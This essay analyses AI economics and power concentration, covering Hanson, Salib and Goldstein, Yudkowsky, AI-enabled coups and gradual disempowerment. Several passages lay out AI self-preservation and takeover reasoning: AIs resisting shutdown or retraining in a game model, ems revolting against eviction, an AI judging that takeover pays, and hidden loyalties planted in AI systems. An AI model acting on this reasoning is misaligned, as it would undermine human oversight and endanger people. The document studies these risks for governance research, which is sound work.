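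A further objection was that cooperation need not reduce flexibility. Clans combine strong cooperation among relatives with weak cooperation among strangers, while a better way of checking reputations could improve both. Hanson answered that every way of cooperating he knew of reduced flexibility, and that he expected this to continue for the foreseeable future. Even if the objection is right, it doesn't favour giant clans, because when strangers can trust each other more easily, deals outside the firm also get cheaper, and by Coase's rule firms have less reason to grow.

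Historically, family clans also faced states, churches and employers strong enough to restrain them. In Hanson's em cities, coalitions of clans dominate politics. A city could guard against nepotism as long as many clans of similar size each had a reason to support the rules, but this would be much harder once a few clans staffed the courts and the police.

### Laws, wary customers and shared faults

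*Competition law* could stop a firm from growing even where growth would be efficient. Shah expects existing institutions to keep companies from gaining too much power, as they do now, and worries more about governments. Dai thinks the law has a gap. It forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, so it might not stop two monopolies in unrelated industries from merging, since they weren't competing. Shah guesses that courts would follow the spirit of the law and block such a merger, but says he would want to ask a lawyer.

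Dai also expects countries to relax such laws if large AGI firms make them richer and stronger. He recalls that many people in the West supported central planning when the Soviet economy seemed to be doing well. He admits that this example is also a warning against forecasts from theory, including his own, because many had favoured planning on theoretical grounds. Shah replies that countries with less efficient economies do not disappear, so only a military threat would force voters to copy the most efficient system. And if several countries each put one AGI in charge, there would be several giants.

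Coase noted that a sales tax encourages firms to grow, because it falls on deals between firms but not on the same work done inside one firm. A government that taxed every sale between AI agents would give their owners a reason to merge.

Customers may not want to depend on a single supplier. When IBM chose an Intel processor for its first personal computer, it insisted on a second source, and Intel licensed its design to AMD. A business that would lose $1,000 if its supplier withdrew, and that puts the chance of this at 5 per cent a year, should be willing to pay up to $50 a year for an alternative. But this reluctance can limit a supplier's size only while an alternative exists, and each customer may leave it to others to keep the second supplier in business.

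*Shared faults* are another reason for caution. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in a few hours. If copies of one mind do all the work, and that mind has a 1 per cent chance each year of a fault that stops every copy, the whole economy has a 1 per cent chance of stopping each year. If ten independent minds with the same risk each do a tenth of the work, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is nearly 10 per cent, but the chance that all ten fail is practically zero. A single owner could run all ten minds, so the risk of shared faults is a stronger reason to have several designs than to have several owners.

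Investors might also hesitate to fund larger firms. Patel expects AI managers to know everything about their firm while its shareholders know as little as they do now. Even if the copies were perfectly loyal to each other, shareholders would still have to trust the group as a whole, and a larger firm would put more of their money at risk.

### What favours a few owners

Small sellers of AI are at a disadvantage because they spread the cost of training over fewer sales. Suppose a mind costs $1 billion to train and $1 per task to run. To break even, a company that sells a billion tasks must charge $2 a task, while one that sells a tenth as many must charge $11. If two companies offer equally good minds, they may undercut each other until the price is close to $1 and neither recovers the cost of training. A company that foresees this may decide not to enter the market. Sellers can avoid this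 problem by offering minds that are good at different things.

The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold each year since 2010, according to an estimate cited by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. At that rate, it grows 1,000- to 3,000-fold in five years, far more than chips have improved. Fewer companies can therefore afford to compete to build the best models, although these companies still overtake one another.

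Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also review evidence that American business has become more concentrated. Across the private sector, the four largest firms' share of sales has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. In retail, it has grown from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. The ten largest companies, most of them in technology, make up about 38 per cent of the value of the US stock market, twice their share in 2010.

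Several studies link market concentration to spending on information technology, so it is reasonable to expect AI to increase concentration too. But this is only indirect evidence about AI markets, and national figures can exaggerate the loss of competition. Most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 came from chains expanding into new areas, and a town where a chain replaces a local shop may have as many shops as before.

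Firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown mainly in sales rather than staff. This fits the argument in Blockworks' *The Coasean Singularity is nigh* that the internet made deals with other firms cheaper and turned companies such as Apple and Nike into coordinators of suppliers around the world. A company can therefore dominate its market while leaving most of the work to others.

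A company that controls a scarce input can gain even more power without becoming large in Coase's sense. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. Electricity comes from many more suppliers, but a new data centre may have to wait years for a grid connection. Data may become scarcer relative to skill. Patel points out that General Motors could copy engineers as good as Tesla's but would still lack the millions of hours of driving records that Tesla used to train its software.

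The owner of such an input can leave the firms that depend on it to manage their own copies. Rising management costs might therefore keep an economy divided among thousands of firms without preventing one supplier from dictating to all of them.

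## Whether property and law would hold among unequal minds

The owner of a chip factory can dictate terms only as long as others respect its claim to the factory. Human investors depend on the same respect, because in Hanson's economy they live on what they own rather than on wages. The minds around them are faster, far more numerous and eventually more capable, but Hanson expects those minds to honour human property for much the same reasons that they would honour each other's.

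### Law before values

In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares living among capable robots to living among human strangers. Someone choosing neighbours might want them to dislike her favourite beaches, so the beaches stay empty, and to like the same mass-produced goods she does, so the goods stay cheap. Hanson thinks it matters far more that everyone accepts the same law as a good enough way to settle disputes, so that nobody turns to "predation or revolution". In his view, what others want hardly matters if they get it mainly through voluntary trade.

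He writes that when robots far surpass people, people will be like someone choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer and mainly needs the residents to leave her savings alone. In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he adds that if robots use the same law to keep the peace with humans as they use among themselves, human "retirement income" should buy a comfortable, though not central, place in their world.

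Hanson relied on the same idea in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. Robots that need property and contracts to deal with each other have a reason not to rob humans, because robbery would weaken rules that they depend on themselves. This argument assumes that

- AIs need enforceable contracts with one another;
- the legal order among AIs is the one that protects humans;
- breaking the law against one group makes everyone else's property less safe;
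- courts and police keep up with the minds they have to restrain.

Even if all four assumptions hold, an AI that only obeyed the law would owe nothing to people without savings, though an AI that cared about humans might feed them.

### Whether AIs would need courts

Two firms need a contract when each could gain by cheating and neither can be sure what the other intends. AIs might have other reasons to trust each other. The superorganisms that Shulman describes, groups of copies with shared aims, would need no courts among their own members. AIs with different goals might inspect each other's programs before making a deal. That is speculative, since nobody can yet reliably read a trained model's intentions from its internal numbers, and a dishonest AI could show its partner one program and run another.

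Reputation could also take the place of courts. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that neighbours in small, close-knit communities settle disputes by informal norms and pay little attention to the law. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that an economy of advanced AIs would be too large and impersonal for such norms to work. But that depends on the number of parties with a reputation to lose, which could be much smaller than the number of minds. If a thousand clans each answered for their members' promises, each clan would need to keep track of only 999 others, even if there were a trillion minds.

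General courts are therefore most clearly needed when there are many unrelated owners. If a few clans or companies did most of the business, they could settle disputes privately, and humans would lose the protection Hanson expects.

### One law or two

Yudkowsky objected in the debate that powerful AIs could keep their agreements with each other while dispossessing humans, since they would need rules only for parties that could retaliate or had something to trade.

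Many human societies have had legal orders of this kind. In the American South before the Civil War, courts enforced contracts among slave owners, including contracts for the sale of people. In the 1830s, the state of Georgia took the land of the Cherokee and gave it to white settlers by lottery. The Cherokee farmed, traded with their neighbours and had a written constitution. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the state ignored the ruling. In 1838 federal troops drove most of the Cherokee west, and thousands died. The settlers could still buy, sell and mortgage land as before.

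Hanson can answer that humans would start with legal rights, because AIs would inherit the legal system from them. Land registers, banks and company law already exist, and AIs that wanted to exclude humans would have to agree on a replacement. This is an advantage, but it may not last. Jewish citizens of Germany had the same property rights as other Germans in 1932, but by 1939 the state had taken most of their businesses or forced them to sell, largely by decree.

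### Whether robbing one group frightens the rest

AIs are unlikely to seize human property if they would lose more than they gain. Suppose humans own 1 per cent of the world's wealth. If the AIs take it and share it out in proportion to what they already own, each becomes about 1 per cent richer. But each may now fear that its own property will be seized too. If owners value each year's income 5 per cent less than the previous year's, an extra risk of one in 2,000 per year of losing everything would cancel the gain. If humans own only a hundredth of 1 per cent, an extra risk of one in 200,000 per year is enough.

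Hanson expects humans' share of wealth to keep shrinking, so by this reasoning they would become less worth robbing even as they grew richer. The reasoning fails if their small share includes something AIs badly need, such as land for power stations.

Hanson's argument also assumes that whoever takes the property suffers the economic losses caused by the fear it creates. In early modern Portugal, the Inquisition concentrated on rich merchants of Jewish descent, took everything they had and used the money to find more victims. According to a history that Salib and Goldstein quote, foreigners could not recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchants. Hanson's argument predicts this damage, but the Inquisition carried on because it kept the proceeds while the whole country suffered the losses. The king and nobles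 could do little to stop it.

In Georgia there was little damage of this kind, because white settlers could be confident that they would not be next. AIs might draw an equally clear line between software minds and biological humans. That would be harder in a world of ems, many of whom would remember being human and might still hold property from their biological lives, or if humans and AIs owned shares in the same companies.

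Some weak groups do keep their property. Salib and Goldstein mention foreign companies and immigrants, who often cannot vote. Courts still enforce their contracts, and few governments tax them so heavily that these rights become worthless, since that would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. But these groups have something to offer and can often take their business elsewhere, whereas Hanson's retired humans might have nowhere else to go.

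### Keeping up with faster minds

If a human court takes a year to decide a case, an em running at a thousand times human speed waits a thousand subjective years for the decision. Judges and police would have to be about as fast as the minds they deal with, so most of them would be ems or AIs. Humans would then depend on enforcers whose work they could not follow in detail.

Building agents that want to comply would reduce this problem. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to obey human laws, which they consider especially urgent because governments increasingly use AI. If it worked, the police would not need to catch every offence. But such agents would obey because of the goals their developers had given them, so human safety would again depend on what AIs want, which Hanson hoped would hardly matter.

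### Evicting emulations

Enforcing property law could provoke a revolt. Shulman raised this possibility in *"Evicting" brain emulations*, a guest post during the 2008 debate that MinibearRex (2012) summarized on LessWrong. He considered ems that earn barely enough to rent their hardware. When copies of a slightly more productive em outbid them, the landlord evicts them, and any em without other hardware stops running.

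Shulman imagined a server farm that houses millions of copies of Alice, an expert in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of Bob already know the new one. The Alices can see that their landlord will soon shut them down. They might use politics or violence to stay alive, and other ems who expected the same fate might help them. Because ems could be smarter, faster and better united than biological humans, Shulman thought the owners would probably lose their property unless they had a reliable way to make ems obey. Ems that were property would have even less reason to respect the law, since it would protect nothing of theirs.

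The slow retirement that Hanson expects for older ems might prevent such revolts. If an em costs 2 an hour to run at full speed, and cost is proportional to speed, it costs about 17.50 a year to run at a thousandth of that speed. A fund of 350, about the cost of a week at full speed, could pay for this indefinitely if it earned 5 per cent a year. Retired ems would then depend on their savings as humans do, and both would want the law to protect savers. But an em might refuse to retire at a speed so slow that the world soon became unrecognizable to it.

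### Owning without controlling

Humans could also lose control of the economy without any theft, as Britain's landed aristocracy gradually did. Before the industrial revolution, landowners held much of the country's productive wealth and dominated Parliament. They had land, coal and money that industry needed, but the fastest growth came from factories and railways, many of whose founders started small and reinvested their profits. As industry grew and more people gained the vote, power moved away from the landowners.

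Human investors might have similar trouble with an economy of AIs. A fund that buys shares in every listed company misses new companies that stay private, and an AI's company might stay private because its founder needs little outside money. Shareholders would also find it even harder to supervise managers who thought a thousand times faster than they did.

Even small losses to humans would compound as the economy grew. Suppose humans own everything at first, but each time the economy doubles, they miss a tenth of the gains that their share would entitle them to. Their share falls to 95 per cent after one doubling and to about half after 14. That would take some 200 years if the economy doubled every 15 years, but only 14 months if it doubled every month. Human wealth would still grow about 8,000-fold over those 14 doublings.

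A group can therefore lose control and still become very rich. Some British aristocratic families still own valuable parts of London, but Russia's revolutionary government seized landowners' estates in 1917 without compensation. The history of the aristocracy is good evidence that capital alone will not keep humans in charge. Whether humans keep their property after losing control depends on the restraint of whoever replaces them. In Hanson's picture, humans are comfortable but marginal retirees who have already given up control, so the comparison weakens his picture less than it weakens the hope that humans will direct an AI economy as its owners.

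### How the law treats AI agents now

AI systems cannot yet own property. Salib and Goldstein write that current law gives them neither rights nor duties, however capable they are. AI systems are the property of the companies that create them, which may copy, change or delete them at will. An AI cannot enforce a contract in its own name, and its owner can take whatever it earns.

AI agents already make contracts, but these bind the people or companies that use the agents. Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract formed by software can be valid if the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

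An AI agent may hold the key to a cryptocurrency wallet and so control the money in it without legally owning it. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, has argued that American company law might allow a workaround in which someone puts software in charge of a limited liability company and the last human member then withdraws. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this.

In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In California, since January 2026, companies that develop or use AI can no longer defend themselves in court by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. New European Union rules for products sold from December 2026 make manufacturers liable for defective software,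 including AI, much as they are for defective machines.

Legislators have shown little interest in making AI systems legal persons. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, but the EU never adopted one. In 2024, Utah passed a law barring the state's public bodies from recognizing an AI as a legal person.

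For now, a contract between two AI agents is a contract between their owners, who rely on the same courts as everyone else. This fits Hanson's assumption of a single legal order, but only because AIs have no claims of their own. A market in which AIs own property and trade for themselves would require new law.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, think such a law would make humans safer. They are concerned with AIs that pursue goals people do not want and would have some chance in a conflict, but could not win it without heavy losses. An owner has good reason to shut down or retrain such an AI, because an AI whose goals overlap with the owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The AI has good reason to resist, because it could not achieve its goals after a shutdown. Only the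 owner benefits from getting a better AI, but if the old one fights back, it endangers everyone who might take the owner's side.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AIs. To "attack" means trying to disempower the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting down or retraining the AI.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
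| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and AIs each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking raises a side's payoff from 0 to 1,000 if the other side attacks, and from 3,000 to 5,000 if it doesn't. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Threatening to punish the AIs does not help, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

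A ban on deleting AIs might not help much either. Suppose humans may still make AIs work for them but must treat them better, so that obedient AIs get 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AIs now prefer obeying to a war that would give them 1,000, and humans prefer this arrangement to the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone. But it works only if a one-sided victory is worth more than 4,000, because the AIs need more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000. Humans would also always be tempted to remove the protection, and AIs would know this.

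Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations can. A contract not to start a war would be useless, since the loser could not go to court afterwards. But courts can enforce a small contract in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. Property rights let the AI keep the computing time, and the right to sue discourages others from damaging the AI to get better terms.

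In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking at the start. An attack ends all future trade, so if trade can continue long enough, each side gains more by trading than by attacking.

They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as finding the opposite. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But all this evidence is about humans dealing with other humans, and heavy trade did not stop Britain and Germany from going to war in 1914.

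### How much the trades can do

The peaceful outcome is more fragile than the total of 5,001 makes it look. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should choose it only if it thinks the other is at least as likely to trade as to attack. If lasting trade is worth 14,000, a one-in-ten chance that the other will trade is enough. Salib and Goldstein think granting rights would help by showing AIs that humans intend to trade.

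Their calculation also values later trades the same as earlier ones. They write that discounting the future would in general only increase the number of trades needed, but this is true only at very low discount rates. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000, which is less than the gain from attacking. The break-even rate is 0.06 per cent per trade. If the two sides trade once a day, that is about 20 per cent a year, so fairly patient parties would keep the peace. If they trade once a month, it is less than 1 per cent a year.

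In the model, the prize for an attack also stays at 5,000, however rich trade has made both sides. In reality, a successful attacker could take much of what the other side had accumulated. An AI considering an attack would compare the value of human property with the value of everything humans might still do for it.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails in the long run if human work stops being useful. Suppose an AI wants only to find prime numbers and is better than humans at every task. If its progress depends on how many chips it has, it may still hire people to maintain its servers, because using its own chips to control repair robots would leave fewer for finding primes. It can pay them in food or energy, which it has to spare. But if energy is the scarce resource, feeding people uses energy the AI needs for finding primes, and it does better to take the power supply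 and let them starve.

A common objection to giving AIs rights is that they could then buy weapons, influence or computing power. Salib and Goldstein answer that without rights a conflict is coming anyway, so at worst rights would delay it. They admit that the delay could be disastrous if an AI used it to grow from a dangerous opponent into an unbeatable one. They would therefore bar AIs from investing in weapons and from improving themselves without human oversight, and would base penalties on how much an offence helped the AI gain power. They would also deny AIs the right to reproduce, because copying is so easy that AIs could soon far outnumber humans. Hanson's economy could not work under that rule, since it grows by copying workers freely.

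The paper's claim that conflict is coming anyway follows from its choice of payoffs. The paper describes these as reasonable but acknowledges that other games might fit the situation better. If developers can build AIs that do not mind being shut down, the prisoner's dilemma does not arise.

The model also treats all AIs as a single player. Salib and Goldstein suggest that this may be realistic, because copies with the same goals could act as one. Hanson's economy has many players, so an AI that attacked humans would have to consider how the other AIs would react. Their reaction matters most to his retired humans, who own property but do no work, because the prospect of future trade gives an AI little reason to spare them. Their protection, if they have any, would come from the AIs' need for secure property among themselves.

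Peace can also survive a shift in power, but on worse terms for the weaker side. In another example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each side more than 40 per cent. If the AIs' chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, they can expect 72 per cent from fighting and humans only 8. A peaceful division is still possible, but it leaves humans with at most 28 per cent. Humans who foresee this shift have a reason to attack while their chances are still even.

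## Whether rivals or governments would end the competition on purpose

Like humans facing ever stronger AIs, states and companies racing to build powerful AI can have a reason to strike early. Each may fear that a rival will get far enough ahead to dictate to it. Governments that fear no particular rival might also end the competition because they dislike its effects on wages, values or human influence. In both cases someone would take control deliberately, even if the economy was working much as Hanson describes.

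### "Total Tech Wars" and the replies

During the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky imagined a state that learns to run researchers on computer chips one day before its rivals. Within two hours, he supposed, its ems might think a million times faster than humans. The state could publish its method, but it would have to trust every other country not to hold back a trick that made that country's ems ten times faster. Shulman added that no American or Chinese president who understood this would leave such a project in private hands. He also thought that owners could keep their property only if they could make ems obey, and he pointed out that a government could then use obedient ems to take over the world.

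Hanson answered in a post called *Total Tech Wars* that anyone can describe a new technology as a battle, because every new technology makes some people richer than others. People who believe that the other side wants total victory stop sharing and trading and put everything into winning, and their rivals may then have to do the same. A total war, he wrote, "exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". He thought emulation would disrupt the world more than any other technology he could foresee, but he saw nothing else about it that led to war. Companies that expected each other to seek ordinary profits would let themselves become interdependent. He also warned that governments tend to overestimate the advantage of being first and have wasted money on many projects to win technological races.

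Yudkowsky replied that whether one side can win everything is a fact about the technology. He described three possibilities:

- Progress is smooth, and nobody can dominate even if everyone keeps secrets.
- Progress is steeper. One project will dominate if all of them keep secrets, but none can if they share.
- Progress has cliffs. Even if projects share everything up to a certain day, the next discovery lets one of them take over.

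Expectations can be self-fulfilling only in the second case, where believing that others will keep secrets is a reason to keep your own. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology probably belonged in the second case and AI in the third. He argued that an AI with goals hostile to ours and a decisive lead might get 10 units of what it wants by trading and 1,000 by taking over, so it would take over.

His example assumes the takeover is certain to work, but even if a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, it should still try whenever its chance of success was above 1 per cent. A human leader who valued world rule only twice as much as peaceful trade would need a chance above 50 per cent. The argument is therefore much weaker for most people than for an AI that always wants more resources.

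In *Singletons Rule OK*, posted the next day, Yudkowsky distinguished having the option to rule the world from using it to hurt anyone. He found a future without a singleton abhorrent because powers that could attack each other would waste vast resources on defence, and nobody could stop an owner from torturing captive minds on private hardware. Even if no AI could leap ahead, he would want uploads to set up something like a constitutional operating system, controlled by majority vote, that would limit what anyone could do with computing power.

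Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose the kind, but he worried about the war that might be needed to create it. A project that announces its AI will take over the world sounds as if it is declaring war on everyone else, and if the AI cannot easily do so, the announcement could cause a serious and needless conflict. In *Stuck In Throat*, he conceded that if nobody can prevent others from building a world-conquering AI, the only reasonable strategy is to build a safe one first. But he doubted that any AI would improve faster than rival teams could react.

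Hanson and Yudkowsky can both be right about fear. The technology determines whether a takeover would succeed, but rivals have to act on what they believe about it, so a false belief that AI has cliffs could start the same fight as a real cliff.

### How large an advantage is decisive

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other superiority large enough for complete world domination. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026) describes a race to gain such an advantage and then destroy or cripple rivals who may be only slightly behind.

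How much richer or more capable a leader must be to end the competition depends on how well its rivals can defend themselves. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi's paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of North Korea. Its economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but it has much more than a twentieth of South Korea's political influence because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. But if only one state could block nuclear missiles, it might conquer the world without being much richer than its rivals.

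Assadi also considers a country that pulls ahead economically. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and he suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country with 15 per cent today to 95 per cent. The 95 per cent figure is somewhat too high, because Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to everyone else's, and the same relative gain would take a country from 15 per cent to about 76 per cent. That country would still produce three times as much as the rest of the world together. Resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. According to *How to make the future better*, a country or company that seized unclaimed resources in the solar system might gain a billion times as much energy.

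Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of the bomb, and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early attack. The US government did neither, which is some evidence that a leader may not press its advantage. But the United States had only about fifty bombs as late as 1948, so its advantage may not have been decisive. Bostrom thinks an AI might be less hesitant than a human government, which has to persuade its own people and may care about more than winning.

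### Striking before power shifts

A state can have good reason to attack even if nobody has a decisive advantage yet. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, since war destroys things they could have divided peacefully. Two of his answers were that each side hides how strong or determined it is, and that neither can bind itself to keep a bargain, which he called a commitment problem. In 2006, Robert Powell showed that when power shifts quickly and by a large amount, the commitment problem alone can cause war.

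Suppose two states, A and B, share resources that yield 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the resources, and the winner would keep the rest. A now has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so it can expect 48 a year from fighting and B can expect 32. Both would prefer an equal division, which gives each 50. But B will finish a powerful AI next year, and A's chance of winning will then fall to 20 per cent.

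| | A expects from war | B expects from war | A's most in a lasting peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 48 a year | 32 a year | 68 a year |
| From next year | 16 a year | 64 a year | 36 a year |

From next year, B would do better by fighting than by keeping a promise to give A 50 a year, so A can count on no more than 36 a year. Over ten years, A expects 480 if it attacks now and at most 424 if it waits, even if B hands over everything in the first year. A therefore attacks, although both sides know that war will leave them 800 to share instead of 1,000.

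Smaller shifts are less dangerous. If A's chance fell only to 45 per cent, B could expect 44 a year from fighting, so it would have no reason to go to war over a promise of 50. Fast growth in AI makes large shifts more likely and leaves less time to negotiate before each one.

Concessions can shift power. Assadi imagines a country that has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war and accepts 60 per cent of the disputed resources instead of fighting. Those resources make it stronger, so it may soon demand more.

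He also discusses ways to make promises binding. Each side could deposit money that it would lose by breaking the agreement, as Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed for climate treaties. In the example, B gains 14 a year for nine years by breaking its promise, so it would have to deposit more than 126 somewhere it could not reach even after winning a war. Rivals might instead build machines together to enforce their treaty, but each would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in them. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote inspection software for an imaginary disarmament treaty. The software had to look honest to expert judges but let one side cheat. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

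### Coups and sabotage

A small group could also use AI to seize power inside a country, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in a 2025 report, *AI-Enabled Coups*. Until now, a coup has needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse, but AI systems could do their jobs. A head of state might make military AI loyal to him personally. A developer might hide a secret loyalty in systems that the army and the civil service later adopt. Or a few people at a company might keep its best AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade and break into computers. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties and giving several independent bodies access to the most capable ones.

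A coup in one of ten equally strong countries would leave the world with ten powers. A coup would produce a singleton only if the country or company was already far ahead, or if many countries used systems with the same hidden loyalty.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think fear of sabotage could instead keep several powers in place. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, also from 2025, they argue that states will sabotage any rival that comes close to dominating the world with AI. States might start by hacking the rival's training runs and, if that failed, bomb its data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try to dominate. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

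The analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear power can wait until it is attacked and then retaliate, but a state that relies on sabotage must find its rival's project and stop it before it succeeds. It would have to decide how much progress to allow, and acting too early or too late could be disastrous. Sabotage also takes fewer resources and does less damage than war, which gives a state that is falling behind a reason to use it sooner.

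Role-playing games offer a little evidence about how people behave in such a race. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes games in which teams play governments and AI companies. The teams often spied on each other and attacked each other's computers, and they found cooperation difficult, but the games frequently ended with several winners instead of one. However, players risk nothing, and the designers set the rules that determine how far a lead can grow. Zweibelson (2023), a strategist at US Space Command, thinks an AI singleton might either end war or start one between those who have it and those still trying to build their own.

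### A future that almost nobody would choose

Fear of a rival is one reason to end the competition, and the results of the competition may be another. Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Nobody was in a position to decide whether humanity should farm, and farming spread because it could feed more people from the same land, even though early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than foragers.

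In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom describes how something similar could happen to artificial minds. Some minds might spend part of their income on art, play, friendship and other things they enjoy, while others spent everything on copying themselves. Suppose the minds that only copy themselves double in number every month, while the others spend a tenth of their income on enjoyment and grow a tenth more slowly. The ratio of enjoyers to copiers then halves every ten months. If the two groups start out equal, only about one mind in a thousand is still an enjoyer after a hundred months. The unconscious workers that Bostrom fears could arise in a similar way, if minds kept replacing their own parts with more efficient modules.

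The same process could change what minds want even if no type dies out. Employers would copy the workers who most enjoyed working or most feared failure, and later generations would find such motives normal. If a government eventually stopped the competition, minds with these motives might decide what to do next.

However, selection need not favour empty lives. In an argument that Assadi traces to Shulman, minds that want a happy future could grow as fast as possible now and spend their wealth once they were safe from competitors. In the example above, they would not fall behind. Competition would then favour patience, which is compatible with many different goals. But these minds would have to keep the same goals through a long period in which acting on them was a disadvantage.

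People today also keep many customs that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Assadi mentions countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He gives two reasons why the freedom to keep such customs may be temporary. First, people now have far more than they need to survive, which a growing population could eventually change. Second, technology has been changing so quickly that selection has had little time to favour whatever works best with any one technology.

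### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how humans could lose control even while each decision looked sensible. Companies that replaced their workers with AI would outcompete those that kept them. Governments would get most of their taxes from AI businesses and could use AI as police and soldiers, so they would depend less on their citizens. The paper compares such governments to states that live on oil revenue and have less need to please voters. Songs, news and even friendships would increasingly come from AI, which would help shape what people thought of these changes.

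These changes would reinforce each other, because AI companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Many separate owners could still be competing at the end, so Hanson might be right about the structure of the economy. But the retired humans he describes would have lost the votes and strikes they could have used to defend their savings.

A government that no longer depends on its citizens has less reason to use new powers on their behalf, which makes central control a less obvious remedy for competition. *How to make the future better* argues that even democratic countries could become autocratic once their economies and armies no longer need human labour. It therefore favours preventing any one country from dominating the rest, for example by developing advanced AI in a multinational project.

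### Three ways to stop selection

Assadi thinks only three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, very strong cooperation between separate powers, or defences so good that people could safely ignore their competitors.

A *world government* could tax or ban anything that competition would otherwise reward. In the example of the two kinds of mind, a 10 per cent tax on the kind that spends everything on copying would cancel its advantage. But like a limit on copying, the tax would have to apply everywhere, which is why Bostrom thought controlling evolution would require a singleton.

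Cooperation sometimes works without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey stopped overfishing by dividing the sea into numbered locations, drawing lots for them and moving along one place each day. Each fisher had a reason to watch the neighbouring location, so they didn't need the police. Countries worldwide have also cooperated to phase out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But refrigerator makers had substitutes, and no country could hope to rule the world by cheating.

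Distance was once a strong defence for foragers on remote islands such as the Andamans, because farmers did not have the ships to reach them. It might also protect settlements in space.

Someone who assigns probabilities to world government, strong cooperation and strong defences can calculate a minimum chance of an evolutionary future. For example, if the chance of no world government is 60 per cent, the chance of no strong cooperation in that case is 70 per cent, and the chance of no strong defences when both are absent is also 70 per cent, the minimum is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 29 per cent. Assadi does not propose numbers, but he argues that people need to be very confident about at least one of the three before they dismiss the possibility of such a future.

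### The case against a single ruler

Hanson regards much of this change as normal, because values have changed greatly throughout history, usually without anyone's permission. He also thinks a world government could be worse than the competition it replaced. Assadi cites Hanson's argument that organisms, software, firms and legal systems all tend to "rot" as they age. Competitors normally replace the ones that decay, but a world government would have no competitors to replace it. Caplan, who disagrees with Hanson about ems, says a worldwide totalitarian state might last longer than earlier ones, because its rulers could forbid all change without falling behind anyone.

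It is much less certain whether a government of AIs would decay. As Assadi points out, AIs need not age, they could correct errors in their own memories, and engineers could restore an earlier version if their goals drifted. If these measures worked, a world government could last, whether it was good or terrible. Otherwise it would be temporary, and rivalry would return when it broke up.

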